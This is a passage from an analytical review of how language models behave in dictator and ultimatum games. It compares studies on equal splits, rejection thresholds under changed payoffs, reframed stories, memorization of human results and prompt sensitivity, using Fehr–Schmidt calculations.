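DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku almost always stayed close to an equal split, which makes them good candidates for a test with new cover stories. Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. A researcher would need to see a very large change in Gemini's splits under a new story before attributing the change to the story.

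Some units were goods people need, such as liters of water and kilograms of rice. These bring the prompts slightly closer to a real situation, but without a setting or characters they are still recognizable dictator games. Long system prompts had more effect than short ones. DeepSeek's system prompt made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini, so a model's choices in a chat product may differ from its choices in an experiment without a system prompt.

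Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested many more stories, with 40 alternative versions of each of seven tasks, most of them written by ChatGPT. In the dictator stories, the model shares a surprise bonus or leftover project funds. In the ultimatum stories, it proposes how to split a research grant or a book advance with a collaborator. They gave all the versions to four small or older models: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3 12B and two versions of Llama 3.1.

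For each model, they fitted a formula that predicts the amount offered from the sum available, using answers from some of the stories. They then applied it to a story they left out and compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted to that story alone. Their measure of the difference runs from 0, when the two formulas give the same results, to 1, when the results never overlap. It averaged 0.525 for the dictator game and 0.480 for ultimatum offers, but only 0.052 for choices between lotteries. A new story therefore made these models much less predictable when sharing money than when weighing risks.

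The measure does not show whether equal splits collapsed, because a large average could come from many small shifts. If one formula predicts a gift of $500 out of $1,000 and the other predicts $450, and the two amounts fall into different bins, the measure treats them as completely different, just as it would treat $500 and $0.

Asking the models to reason step by step made their behavior much more consistent across stories in games with an explicit table of payoffs. It had almost no effect in the dictator game, and it made offers less consistent in the ultimatum game, where the average difference rose by 0.093. Dong and colleagues suggest that written reasoning can strengthen ideas of fairness specific to a story. For example, reasoning about a book advance may bring up who did the writing.

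The plain ultimatum game has an anonymous participant, while the ultimatum stories have a collaborator "who was also involved in the work" and so has some claim to the money. The dictator stories keep an anonymous "Recipient #27", randomly assigned to the model. That detail makes them look like experiments wherever the money comes from, so the models may well have recognized most of them. If so, differences between the dictator stories are more likely to come from cues such as an earned bonus than from the models recognizing some stories and not others.

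## Do models still reject low offers when the story or the payoffs change?

Many language models accept low offers even in the plain ultimatum game, so a new story can't reduce their rejections by much. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) offered 17 open-weight models 8 of 40 euros, and the models accepted in 80% of about 170,000 games. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder accepts a fifth of the money if α, the weight it puts on getting less than the proposer, is below one third. A single fixed offer shows only whether a responder's α is above or below that value.

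Each prompt in these games also gave the model one of five personalities. At the first level, the model was told to put fairness and cooperation before personal gain, and at the fifth, to pursue its own interests ruthlessly. Acceptance rose from 69% at the first level to 92% at the third, then fell to 75% at the fifth. The fall is odd, since a selfish responder would take the 8 euros. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models resist the most selfish roles. But the fifth description also mentions enjoying other people's suffering, which gives the model a reason to reject the offer.

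The acceptance rate averaged 80% but varied widely between models. Five accepted every time, whatever personality they were assigned, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted only 20% of the time. Differences between models accounted for 42% of the variation in responses, and the assigned level of selfishness accounted for only 4%. In a smaller test of two commercial models, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer and GPT-4.1 switched erratically between accepting and rejecting.

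The personalities changed the models' explanations far more than their choices. Fairness was mentioned in 89% of explanations at the least selfish level and 9% at the most selfish, so a responder's stated reasons are a poor predictor of whether it will reject an offer.

Ferraz and colleagues also tried stronger prompts on five of the models. The prompts told the least selfish responders that they felt compelled to respond to unfair treatment even at a cost, and the most selfish that 8 euros is better than nothing. Acceptance then rose with selfishness in most cases. The models can evidently reject offers when prompted to, but these prompts come close to telling them which choice to make.

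Ferraz and colleagues report that people accepted the same offer 81% of the time, but this close match with the models is doubtful. They write in their introduction that more selfish people accept unfair offers more readily, yet in their results acceptance falls by 76 percentage points from the least to the most selfish people. This contradiction could be explained if rejection was coded as the fair choice in the human data and Ferraz and colleagues read it as acceptance. People would then have accepted only 19% of the time, and the models would be far more accepting than people.

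Gemma-7B accepts almost any positive offer, and its results are similarly hard to interpret. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimates its α at about 0.45, but a responder with that α would refuse 2 units out of 10. Giving the players male or female names barely changed the lowest offer Gemma accepted, which was about 1.5 units for both and so had little room to fall.

### Why the offers must follow a fixed schedule

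Researchers can investigate why a model rejects an offer by changing what the responder gets for rejecting. Bin Tareaf does this in SILICA, the set of test environments he released in August 2026. He gave twelve open-weight models four versions of an ultimatum game over 100 points: the plain game, two versions with new stories, and one in which a responder who rejects gets 40 points instead of nothing.

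A responder who cares only about its own points should now refuse anything below 40. A model that repeats what it has read about people would behave differently. Teo puts the usual human finding at frequent rejection below roughly 30% of the total, and Bin Tareaf at about a third. The two explanations lead to different choices only in a narrow range:

| Offer out of 100 | Model repeating the human threshold | Model maximizing its own points |
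|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Between 30 and 40 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Above 40 | Accepts | Accepts |

In the original design, each model played against a copy of itself, so the offers it received depended on the offers it made. Seven of nine models never received an offer between 30 and 40, so the design couldn't show how they would respond to one. The gap arose because most models usually offered more or less than that. In the plain game, seven of the twelve models offered about half on average and three offered about a fifth. Bin Tareaf therefore added a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50, including 33 and 37, and tested every model on it in both the plain and the changed-payoff version.

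The narrow range applies only to models that reproduce memorized human behavior. Textbooks also contain the answer that a rational responder accepts any positive amount. A model that repeats this answer would accept 10 points even when rejecting would earn it 40. Every offer below 40 therefore distinguishes a model that repeats the textbook answer from one that calculates which choice earns more.

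### How twelve models responded

Bin Tareaf reports a threshold for each model that has one. Each threshold seems to be the highest offer the model usually refuses, rather than the lowest it accepts, since the model with a threshold of 30 refuses 30 and accepts 33.

| Models | Threshold when rejection began to pay 40 points |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill | Where the payoffs require it: refused 10 to 37, accepted 40 and above |
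| Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B | Rose from 25 to 33 and from 33 to 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B | Fell from 33 to 10 and from 50 to 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | Appeared at 30, with none in the plain game |
| Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B | None |

R1-Distill, a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, is the only one of the twelve with reasoning training. It refused the offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games. In a 2024 ultimatum study that Teo reviews, Kitadai and colleagues likewise found that agents with better reasoning played closer to the theoretical solution than to human results. But one small model is weak evidence that reasoning has an effect, and Bin Tareaf calls the R1-Distill result exploratory.

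He describes Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B as moving partway toward the right threshold. This seems too harsh for Qwen2.5-7B. Accepting an offer of 40 and rejecting it both pay 40, so the model loses nothing if it refuses 40 and accepts the next higher offer. Mistral's threshold also moved closer to 40, but in the wrong direction, since a reward for rejecting is a reason to reject more.

Three models had no threshold in the changed-payoff version. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even when that meant taking 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 rejected offers too rarely and with too little pattern for Bin Tareaf to locate a threshold.

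Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B instead refused nearly every offer in the plain game, even though accepting always earns points. Inequality aversion can't explain refusing an equal split, which gives both players 50 points. Low rejection rates are therefore common among models but not universal, and a high rate doesn't necessarily come from a concern for fairness.

These extremes also show why a model's total score can mislead. R1-Distill made the highest-paying choice in 98% of cases, and the median model did so in 61%. But most offers on the schedule are below 40, so a model could score well in the changed-payoff version by rejecting nearly everything.

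All twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the largest has 32 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about today's leading systems. Bin Tareaf worked alone, and no independent analyst reviewed his code, though he published it along with the complete records.

### What would an inequality-averse responder do?

Bin Tareaf credits a model with something like an outcome preference only if it has a threshold for rejecting offers and shifts that threshold to match the payoff from rejecting. Only one of his twelve models meets this standard. The Fehr–Schmidt formula provides a check on this conclusion because it predicts where a fair-minded responder's threshold should move.

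Accepting an offer of x points, with x below 50, is worth x − α(100 − 2x) to the responder. In the plain game, this gives the usual acceptance threshold of 100α/(1 + 2α), which is 25 points when α = 0.5.

Now suppose that rejecting pays the responder 40 points and the proposer nothing. The responder ends up ahead by 40, so rejecting yields 40 − 40β, where β is the weight on being ahead. The responder is indifferent when the two utilities are equal, which gives a threshold of

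x = [100α + 40(1 − β)] / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5, the threshold rises from 25 to 45 if β is zero, and to 40 if β is 0.25. Dislike of being behind (α) raises the threshold, because accepting an offer of 40 leaves the proposer with more than the responder. Dislike of being ahead (β) lowers it, because a responder who rejects gets 40 points while the proposer gets nothing. The two effects cancel when β is half of α, and the threshold is then 40.

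| Responder | α | β | Threshold in the plain game | Threshold when rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Minds only being ahead | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 32 |
| Average human weights | 0.425 | 0.291 | 23 | 38 |
| Minds only being behind | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 45 |
| Minds both | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 | 40 |
| Minds both, being ahead more | 0.5 | 0.6 | 25 | 33 |
| Minds both, being behind more | 1 | 0.5 | 33 | 40 |

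The human weights in the third row are the averages from Nunnari and Pozzi's first meta-analysis. On Bin Tareaf's schedule, a responder with those weights and a selfish responder would both refuse 37 and accept 40, as R1-Distill did. R1-Distill's threshold therefore shows that it responds to payoffs, but not whether it cares about fairness. Its choices in the plain game are more informative, because a selfish responder accepts every offer in that game, while one with average human weights refuses offers below 23.

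The formula can account for the models that moved partway. A responder with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 has thresholds of 25 and 33, the values for Qwen3-14B. One with α = 1 and β = 0.5 has thresholds of 33 and 40, the values for Qwen2.5-7B. So these models may not have fallen short. They could be fair-minded responders, for whom 40 is not necessarily the right threshold. Bin Tareaf's standard fits a responder who cares only about its own points.

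This is still weak evidence that the two models are inequality averse. The formula has two adjustable weights, so it can match many pairs of thresholds, but not all. β must be above 1 for a threshold to fall when rejection starts to pay, so no weights that Fehr and Schmidt consider plausible fit Qwen2.5-14B or Mistral.

### Did Qwen3-32B remember the human threshold?

Bin Tareaf calls Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorized boundary. When rejecting an offer earned the model 40 points, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Its threshold of about a third matches the usual account of human responders, not the threshold of 40 that would have earned it the most points.

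The model had no threshold in the plain game, which is hard to explain if it had memorized the human one, because it should have recalled that threshold most easily there. Perhaps the model remembered both textbook answers, accepting any offer and rejecting offers below the human threshold, and a payment for rejecting made it switch from the first to the second. The study has no condition that tests this.

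Another explanation of Qwen3-32B's choices also fits the formula. A responder with α = 0 and β = 0.2 would accept every positive offer in the plain game. In the changed game its threshold would be 32, so it would refuse 30 and accept 33, as Qwen3-32B did. A player with β = 0.2 would also give nothing in the dictator game, so if Qwen3-32B gives anything there, that would count against this explanation.

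Everything here depends on what the proposer gets after a rejection. If the proposer also got 40 points, rejecting would leave no gap and β would drop out of the calculation:

x = (100α + 40) / (1 + 2α)

This is never below 40. Inequality aversion could then not explain Qwen3-32B's threshold of 30 or Qwen3-14B's of 33, and memory would better explain both. Running the schedule with each payoff for the proposer would therefore be a useful test. A selfish responder's threshold would stay at 40 in both versions, while the threshold of a responder with average human weights would rise from 38 to about 45.

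SILICA contains stronger evidence from another game that Qwen3-32B draws on memory. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players often defect in the last round because the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better choice in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Neither selfishness nor fairness would explain this, but a remembered pattern of last-round defection would. Three of the ten models for which he reports this comparison defected in the final round without an incentive.

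A model that accepts every offer may also be taking the payoffs into account. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, accepting 10 points keeps the total at 100, while rejecting reduces it to the responder's 40. A responder that gives the proposer's points one third as much weight as its own is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, since 10 + 90/3 = 40. Qwen3-8B's choices fit a concern for the total, recall of the textbook equilibrium, or a habit of accepting. A researcher could separate these explanations by raising the reward for rejecting above 100 points, so that rejecting gives the larger total.

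### What people do when rejection pays

There is no simple human threshold to compare with these results. In *Outside Options and Social Comparison in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Knez and Camerer (1995) had proposers make offers out of 10 dollars to two responders at once. One responder got 2 dollars after a rejection and the other got 4. Responders rejected about half of the offers, more than in similar experiments, and the rate stayed high over five trials.

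Knez and Camerer suggest that players disagreed about how much money there was to divide, each adopting the view that favored them. For example, a responder with a guaranteed 4 dollars might regard only the other 6 as open to bargaining and expect half of that, for a total of 7. The proposer might think 5 out of 10 is fair.

The same reasoning in SILICA's game would lead a responder to expect 70 of the 100 points. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't produce a threshold that high, since its thresholds never exceed one half. A model that copied people in the changed-payoff version might therefore reject far more often than one that maximized its points. A threshold of exactly 40 would suggest that the model was not copying people.

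### Would a new story change the threshold?

SILICA's two versions with new stories address this question most directly. Bin Tareaf reports them in a supplementary table, along with the models' answers when he asked whether they recognized the game, but he bases his conclusions about rejection on the changed payoffs. Responders have also received less attention in other work on disguises. Cook and colleagues, for example, asked their models only what to offer. Araujo and Uhlig asked for minimum acceptable shares, but in games with unusual amounts and roles.

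A new story could make a model more or less willing to reject a low offer. In the scenarios by Chan and colleagues, larger instruction-trained versions of GPT-3 recommended refusing stingy offers more often, even though refusing did not reduce the proposer's payoff. Those stories may have included a reason to feel insulted, which a bare offer of points lacks.

How the prompt presents punishment may matter too. Rejecting a low offer means paying to punish the proposer, and SILICA's public goods game offers costly punishment more explicitly. The models bought it in a median of 97% of runs, at a median cost of 2.5 points per agent per round, so weak rejection in the ultimatum game does not reflect a general unwillingness to pay for punishment. Qwen3-8B, which accepted every ultimatum offer, never bought punishment. Neither did Qwen3-14B, although it refused ultimatum offers up to 25. The name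 of an option may encourage its use, so these results do not show that the models punished in order to enforce a norm.

A better test would change the story and the payoffs separately. The telescope story could be adapted for this by having the laboratories divide the night into 100 six-minute blocks, because whole hours don't allow offers between three hours and four. If Marlow refuses an offer, Marlow would get nothing in one version and 40 equally useful blocks on another telescope in the other.

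Suppose the draft gives Marlow 35 blocks. A model that applies the human threshold of a third accepts in both versions, while a model that maximizes Marlow's observing time accepts in the first and refuses in the second. Testing the same two payoffs in the plain wording would show whether the story changes how the model responds to the incentive. For the reasons given above, the researcher would also have to state what the drafting laboratory gets after a refusal.

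### Can the layout of the prompt change a choice?

Re-rendering a prompt changes its form but not the story or the payoffs. Bin Tareaf compared how much this shifts a model's choices with the effect of changing the content, such as adding a new personality, a moral framing or a request to reason step by step.

| Type of change | Comparisons with a significant shift | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rendering | 8 of 71 | 11% |
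| Changed content or design | 56 of 111 | 50% |

Most of the models' sensitivity was therefore to content, which is easier to defend because new information can be a good reason to choose differently. But re-rendering also caused some large shifts. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 40 for Llama 3.1. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

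These counts come from the repeated dilemma, the public goods game and the naming game. The one-shot games, including the ultimatum game, had only two runs for each altered prompt, so Bin Tareaf treats those results as descriptive. Two runs per prompt can't show how stable a model's rejections are.

Teo proposes testing for memorization by presenting a game in at least five equivalent wordings. He expects answers retrieved from training text to vary more across the wordings than human choices do. But a model that has seen a famous result in many wordings might retrieve it just as reliably from a new one, so stable choices don't rule out memorization. Choices may also vary for other reasons, such as a preference for the first option in a list.

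Such a preference can be mistaken for memory, as it was at first in Bin Tareaf's naming game, where all agents saw the names in the same order and agreed instantly. His program also chose the first name whenever it couldn't read a model's answer, which could have produced the same result.

When the list was shuffled separately for each agent, five models needed between 75 and 129 interactions to agree. They had previously agreed within 50, the earliest point at which his rule could detect agreement. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. R1-Distill was as fast as before but settled on a different name.

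The ultimatum results need a similar control. A model that accepts every offer or rejects every offer might simply prefer whichever answer comes first. Repeating the schedule of offers with "accept" and "reject" in both orders would test this, as long as the program records unreadable answers separately from both choices.

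## What happens when the amounts and roles are unusual?

In a plain dictator game with 100 points, a gift of 50 is both the midpoint of the scale and the gift that leaves the two players with equal amounts. A model that habitually answers "half" therefore gives the same answer as a model that avoids unequal outcomes, but their answers can differ when the amounts are unusual.

Suppose the giver holds E points, the recipient starts with R, and the experimenter multiplies each gift by m before passing it on. A gift of g makes the players equal when E − g = R + mg, so

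g = (E − R) / (1 + m)

| Version (the giver starts with 100) | Gift that makes the players equal | Payoffs after a gift of 50 (giver, recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient starts with nothing | 50 | 50, 50 |
| Recipient starts with 40 | 30 | 50, 90 |
| Recipient starts with nothing, gifts are tripled | 25 | 50, 150 |

Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, nobody gives more than it takes to make the payoffs equal, so a gift of 50 in either of the last two rows suggests the habit. Both rows are versions with changed payoffs, not disguised ones.

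The tripled version has a weakness. Some givers may care less about the gap than about how much good the gift does. Take a giver who maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the two payoffs, which means that an extra point matters less to a player who already has many. With gifts multiplied by m, the sum is

ln(100 − g) + ln(mg)

The multiplier only adds a constant, ln m, so this altruist's best gift is 50 whatever m is. A model that always says "half" would give the same amount. When the recipient starts with 40 and gifts are not multiplied, the same altruist gives 30, and would give 50 only if they weighted the recipient's payoff 1.8 times as heavily as their own. Unequal starting amounts are therefore the better test. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015) proposes a version for people in which the dictator starts with 75% of the money and the recipient with 25%, so a gift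 of 25% of the total makes them equal.

### What models do when half is not equal

Most of the evidence on models comes from multiplied gifts or similar changes in value. In an earlier experiment, ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give away half, which the researchers interpreted as fairness. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, repeated the experiment with a multiplier and concluded that half was a focal point, an answer that stands out regardless of the payoffs. The more advanced GPT-4o made choices that fit altruism better than inequality aversion, the desire to reduce the gap between payoffs.

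A consistency test can't show whether a model takes the conversion rates between points and money into account. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models divide 100 points with another agent 25 times, with points converting into money at different rates for the two players. They scored how closely each model's choices fitted those of someone maximizing a stable preference, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-4o scored 0.994 and DeepSeek-V3 0.999, above the averages of 0.860 to 0.967 in comparable experiments with people. But a model that ignored the rates and gave 50 points every time would score 1, because an altruist who maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the two payoffs would make the same choices.

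Half also seems to be an upper limit on giving. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 46.4% in the plain dictator game, 49.1% when the prompt described it as a generous decision maker, and 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish. A generous player could give 70%, but this model seems to treat generosity as an equal split.

Researchers can also remove the option of splitting a sum in half. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports GPT-4o's choices in six dictator games that the economists Charness and Rabin had run with people. The dictator picks "Left" or "Right", each of which fixes both players' payoffs. GPT-4o answered each game 1,000 times, and its share of "Left" answers differed from the human share by an average of 42 percentage points. A model can thus resemble people, or at least look fair, when it divides a round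 sum, yet choose very differently from them when it compares two unusual pairs of payoffs.

A model might also give an unequal answer because it failed to work out how to make the outcomes equal. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models for the fairest way to hand out indivisible goods that were worth different amounts to each person. The models rarely produced the allocation with the smallest gap, which people often prefer. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose from a menu of allocations, they consistently picked the equal one. Working out that a recipient with 40 points needs 30 more is far easier, so trouble with arithmetic is unlikely to explain why a current model answers 50. A menu showing both players' final payoffs would rule out that explanation, but the format itself might affect the answers. In the study by Wang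 and colleagues, switching from open answers to multiple choice significantly changed the models' outputs in about half of the games.

The habit is weaker in longer negotiations. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents share resources for projects with different needs, so unequal divisions can be better for both. The two agents asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds overall, ranging from 10.7% for GPT-5 Mini to 15.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about half of those rounds, the pair could have reached a better result.

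### Which changes ought to matter?

A model whose offers change with the amounts may be showing good judgment or reacting to irrelevant details. To tell these apart, Dong and colleagues split a game's description into x, everything that affects the payoffs, and z, everything else. In an ultimatum game, x includes the stake, the possible offers, the roles and what happens after a rejection. The proposer's label, such as "Employee 47" or "Player A", belongs to z. If exactly one way of choosing is best for each x, a model that chooses well must choose the same way whenever x is the same.

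This rules out reactions to z but doesn't say how a choice should respond to x. For that one needs an account of what the player wants. For a dictator who wants equal outcomes, the answers are as follows:

| Change | Effect on the share given |
|---|---|
| Recipient starts with 40 | Falls from 50% to 30% |
| Every amount is ten times larger | None |
| Giver has money from elsewhere | Rises if the giver counts that money and the recipient has less; otherwise none |
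| The other player is an AI | Depends on what money is worth to an AI |
| Model advises the giver instead of playing | None, unless the adviser puts the client's interests first |
| Prompt repeats an instruction | None |

In the ultimatum game, a proposer has one good reason to offer a smaller share when all the amounts are scaled up. Rejecting 10% of 10 dollars costs a responder 1 dollar, while rejecting 10% of 10,000 dollars costs 1,000, so the proposer may expect low offers to be accepted more often at high stakes. This reason doesn't apply in the dictator game, because the recipient can't reject the offer.

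A fair-minded player could reasonably give more to a person than to an AI model. A person can buy lunch with ten dollars, but it is unclear what an AI would do with the money.

### Six models with people and AIs in both roles

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) varied the stake and the players in an ultimatum game. The stake was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, and either a person or an AI filled each role. The models advised the proposer when it was a person but played for themselves when it was an AI. The prompts explained the rules in a few sentences without naming the game. In response to separate prompts, the models stated the lowest share a responder should accept.

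| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini comes closest to the self-interested equilibrium in both roles. Mistral keeps an average of about 38% for itself as a proposer, but as a responder it would on average reject anything under 47%. These averages contradict each other, because no single attitude to unequal outcomes would lead a player to choose a share for itself that it would refuse if offered.

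Offers differ widely between conditions, which the averages don't show. By one of Araujo and Uhlig's estimates, Llama 3.3 offers 91.6% of 10 dollars when it plays for itself against another AI, and about 20% when it advises a person, though the payoffs are the same. For some models, the Federal Reserve study found a similar gap between advising and playing. An adviser's reason to favor the client may explain the lower offer, but it can't explain why the model gives away nearly everything when it plays for itself.

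For the distilled DeepSeek model, the stake matters in only one of the four pairings. These figures come from Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression:

| Who proposes to whom | Offer at $10 | Offer at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI to AI | 54% | 6% |
| AI to person | 50% | 50% |
| Person, advised by the model, to AI | 10% | 10% |
| Person, advised by the model, to person | 49% | 46% |

An equal split appears at every stake when the responder is a person, but mostly disappears when the responder is an AI. This pattern is equally consistent with a norm about how to treat people and with knowledge that people reject low offers. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that such generosity may reflect "received wisdom from human experiments". Gemma, by contrast, offers people about 24 percentage points less on average than it offers AIs.

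Araujo and Uhlig call offers above half an "Altruistic Mode" and suspect that training on human feedback has made some models too polite, but they didn't test this. Many of the models' stated reasons instead describe rejection as the main danger and a generous offer as a way to avoid it. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep 1 dollar and give an AI 9 to make a payoff above zero more likely. Since Araujo and Uhlig ran only the ultimatum game, they can't separate generosity from exaggerated caution. Caution about rejection can't explain all cases of models offering more than half, because Einwiller and colleagues saw models do so in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse.

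Araujo and Uhlig's estimate of how much money the models give up also needs careful interpretation, because very different behavior can produce the same loss. Llama 3.3, playing for itself against another AI, loses 96% of the payoff it could have had because it gives nearly everything away. GPT-5 mini also loses 96% when it advises a person against an AI, because the offers it recommends are slightly too low. They average about 0.7%, and Araujo and Uhlig assume that the other AI rejects anything below about 0.8%, which is GPT-5 mini's own average minimum in that pairing.

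### Ten models and 200,000 rupees

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) borrows its design from a 2011 experiment in Northeast India, in which villagers played an ultimatum game for 20 to 20,000 rupees, roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator game, and told each model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees. They asked each of ten models 150 times per condition. Two of the model names are doubtful, because the paper's list of data sources gives "Opus 4.1" as Claude Opus 4.5 and "GPT-5.1" as GPT-5.

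Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Opus 4.1. The table shows average shares for four models and for the villagers.

| Player and game | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers, ultimatum | 24% | 17% | 14% | 12% | – |
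| GPT-5.1, ultimatum | 50% | 44% | 43% | 42% | 48% |
| GPT-5.1, dictator | 46% | 39% | 13% | 27% | 47% |
| GPT-4, ultimatum | 17% | 18% | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| GPT-4, dictator | 49% | 48% | 50% | 48% | 49% |
| Sonnet 4.5, ultimatum | 39% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Sonnet 4.5, dictator | 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ultimatum | 6% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, dictator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

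In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject the offer, which gives the proposer a reason to offer more than in the dictator game, never less. A fair-minded player gives half in both games, and a selfish one gives nothing as a dictator and something as a proposer. GPT-4 gives half in the dictator game and less in the ultimatum game, which fits neither type of player. Polachek and colleagues conclude that such models don't grasp the strategic difference between the games.

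The wording of the prompts is another possible explanation. The 2011 instructions were written to encourage low offers, and the models' prompts kept that encouragement. The dictator prompt has two sentences explaining that giving as little as possible earns the most. The ultimatum prompt has a longer argument, which includes two statements that a money-minded responder should accept any positive offer. A model that follows the advice in its prompt would offer less where the advice is stronger. The two games therefore differ in how strongly the prompt encourages low offers, as well as in whether the responder can reject. GPT-4's gifts of about half in the dictator game are more striking because the prompt explicitly advised against them.

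The effect of the stake is harder to justify. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly a fifth of 2,000, and all 300 of its answers at each stake were the same. GPT-5.1's gifts as a dictator fell from 46% to 13% and then rose to 47% as the stake grew. There is no obvious reason to be stingy only at the middle stakes, though a player might become less generous as the sums grow. Something about the particular numbers seems to drive these choices. A researcher who tested Sonnet at only one stake could have reported either a firm commitment to equal splits or the opposite, depending on whether that stake was 200 or 2,000 rupees.

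Repeating an instruction also had large effects. Every prompt began with an instruction to respond as if the model were human. One version of the ultimatum prompt repeated this instruction near the end, with the payoffs unchanged. The repetition raised offers by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4, and lowered them by 7 for Sonnet 4.5.

### Richer proposers and poorer responders

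Some of the villagers had earned between 37 and 1,280 rupees in an earlier task, 493 on average, and these earnings made no significant difference to their offers. Nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt gave them 493 rupees. Offers fell by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, and by about 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The tenth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, offered one point more.

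If anything, a concern for equal outcomes should push the other way, toward giving a smaller share as the stake grows. Suppose the other player has no money and the proposer counts its own 493 rupees. At a stake of 20 rupees, even giving everything away leaves the proposer far ahead. At 2,000, equality takes a gift of (2,000 + 493)/2, or about 1,247 rupees, which is 62% of the stake. At 200,000, the equalizing share is 50.1%. But the prompts gave only the proposer's wealth, and a model that assumed the other player had as much would have no reason to change its offer in either direction.

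Selfish calculation could explain the drop, because a proposer with savings can better afford to risk a rejection. A dictator's offer can't be rejected, so a similar drop in the dictator game would be evidence against this explanation. The drop may also occur because mentioning money at the start makes the prompt sound more like business.

Stating the responder's wealth gives a more direct test. Bershadskyy, Sachs and Weimann (2024), in *ChatGPT's financial discrimination between rich and poor*, had people and ChatGPT make ultimatum offers to responders of varying wealth. Human proposers favored poor responders, as participants expected, but ChatGPT favored rich ones, which participants did not expect. Neither inequality aversion nor a habit of offering half can explain ChatGPT's offers, since that habit would produce the same offer for rich and poor responders alike. A selfish proposer might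 offer rich responders more because they can better afford to turn down a low offer.

### Are the models copying published experiments?

Araujo and Uhlig consider a "Parrot Mode", in which models copy responses from the experimental literature, but dismiss it in a footnote. Their analysis of the models' stated reasons suggests to them that copying plays little or no part.

Those reasons are weak support because, as Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn, a stated reason doesn't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. The prompt did require the reason before the number, so the reason could have influenced the choice, but a model can still repeat a familiar offer and justify it in its own words. Some of the reasons they describe also suggest the opposite. A noticeable share mention Nash equilibrium, reciprocity or strategies for repeated games, sometimes wrongly, as with "tit-for-tat", which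 makes no sense in a single round. The prompts contained none of these terms, so the models must have learned them in training.

The offers are better evidence against copying, at least for some models. People rarely offer more than half. They tend to offer a smaller share as the sum grows, but the villagers' average offer only halved, from 24% to 12%, when the stake rose a thousandfold. A model copying these results would not offer 68% on average, or drop from 54% to 6% over an equally large rise. GPT-5 mini's tiny offers and near-zero minimum, however, match the rational solution given in textbooks, so they could come from calculation or from memory. Araujo and Uhlig define parroting as copying experimental responses, so their definition leaves out memorizing the textbook solution.

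DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in the rupee experiment shows that recalled research can influence a model's choice without determining it. Polachek and colleagues print two examples, both from a prompt that never names the game. In one, the model writes "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally", and in the other it names the ultimatum game. In both, it recalls that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40% and that people often reject offers below 20%. It then weighs these figures against the prompt's advice to offer the minimum and leans toward 5 of the 20 rupees, less than the average it recalled. These examples are not typical, since the model's most common offer was a single rupee, and the prompt encouraged it to think about what people do by telling it to respond as a human. Still, the model used the literature to estimate what a responder would accept, rather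 than copying an answer or reasoning only from the payoffs.

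## Do trust and cooperation survive a change of story?

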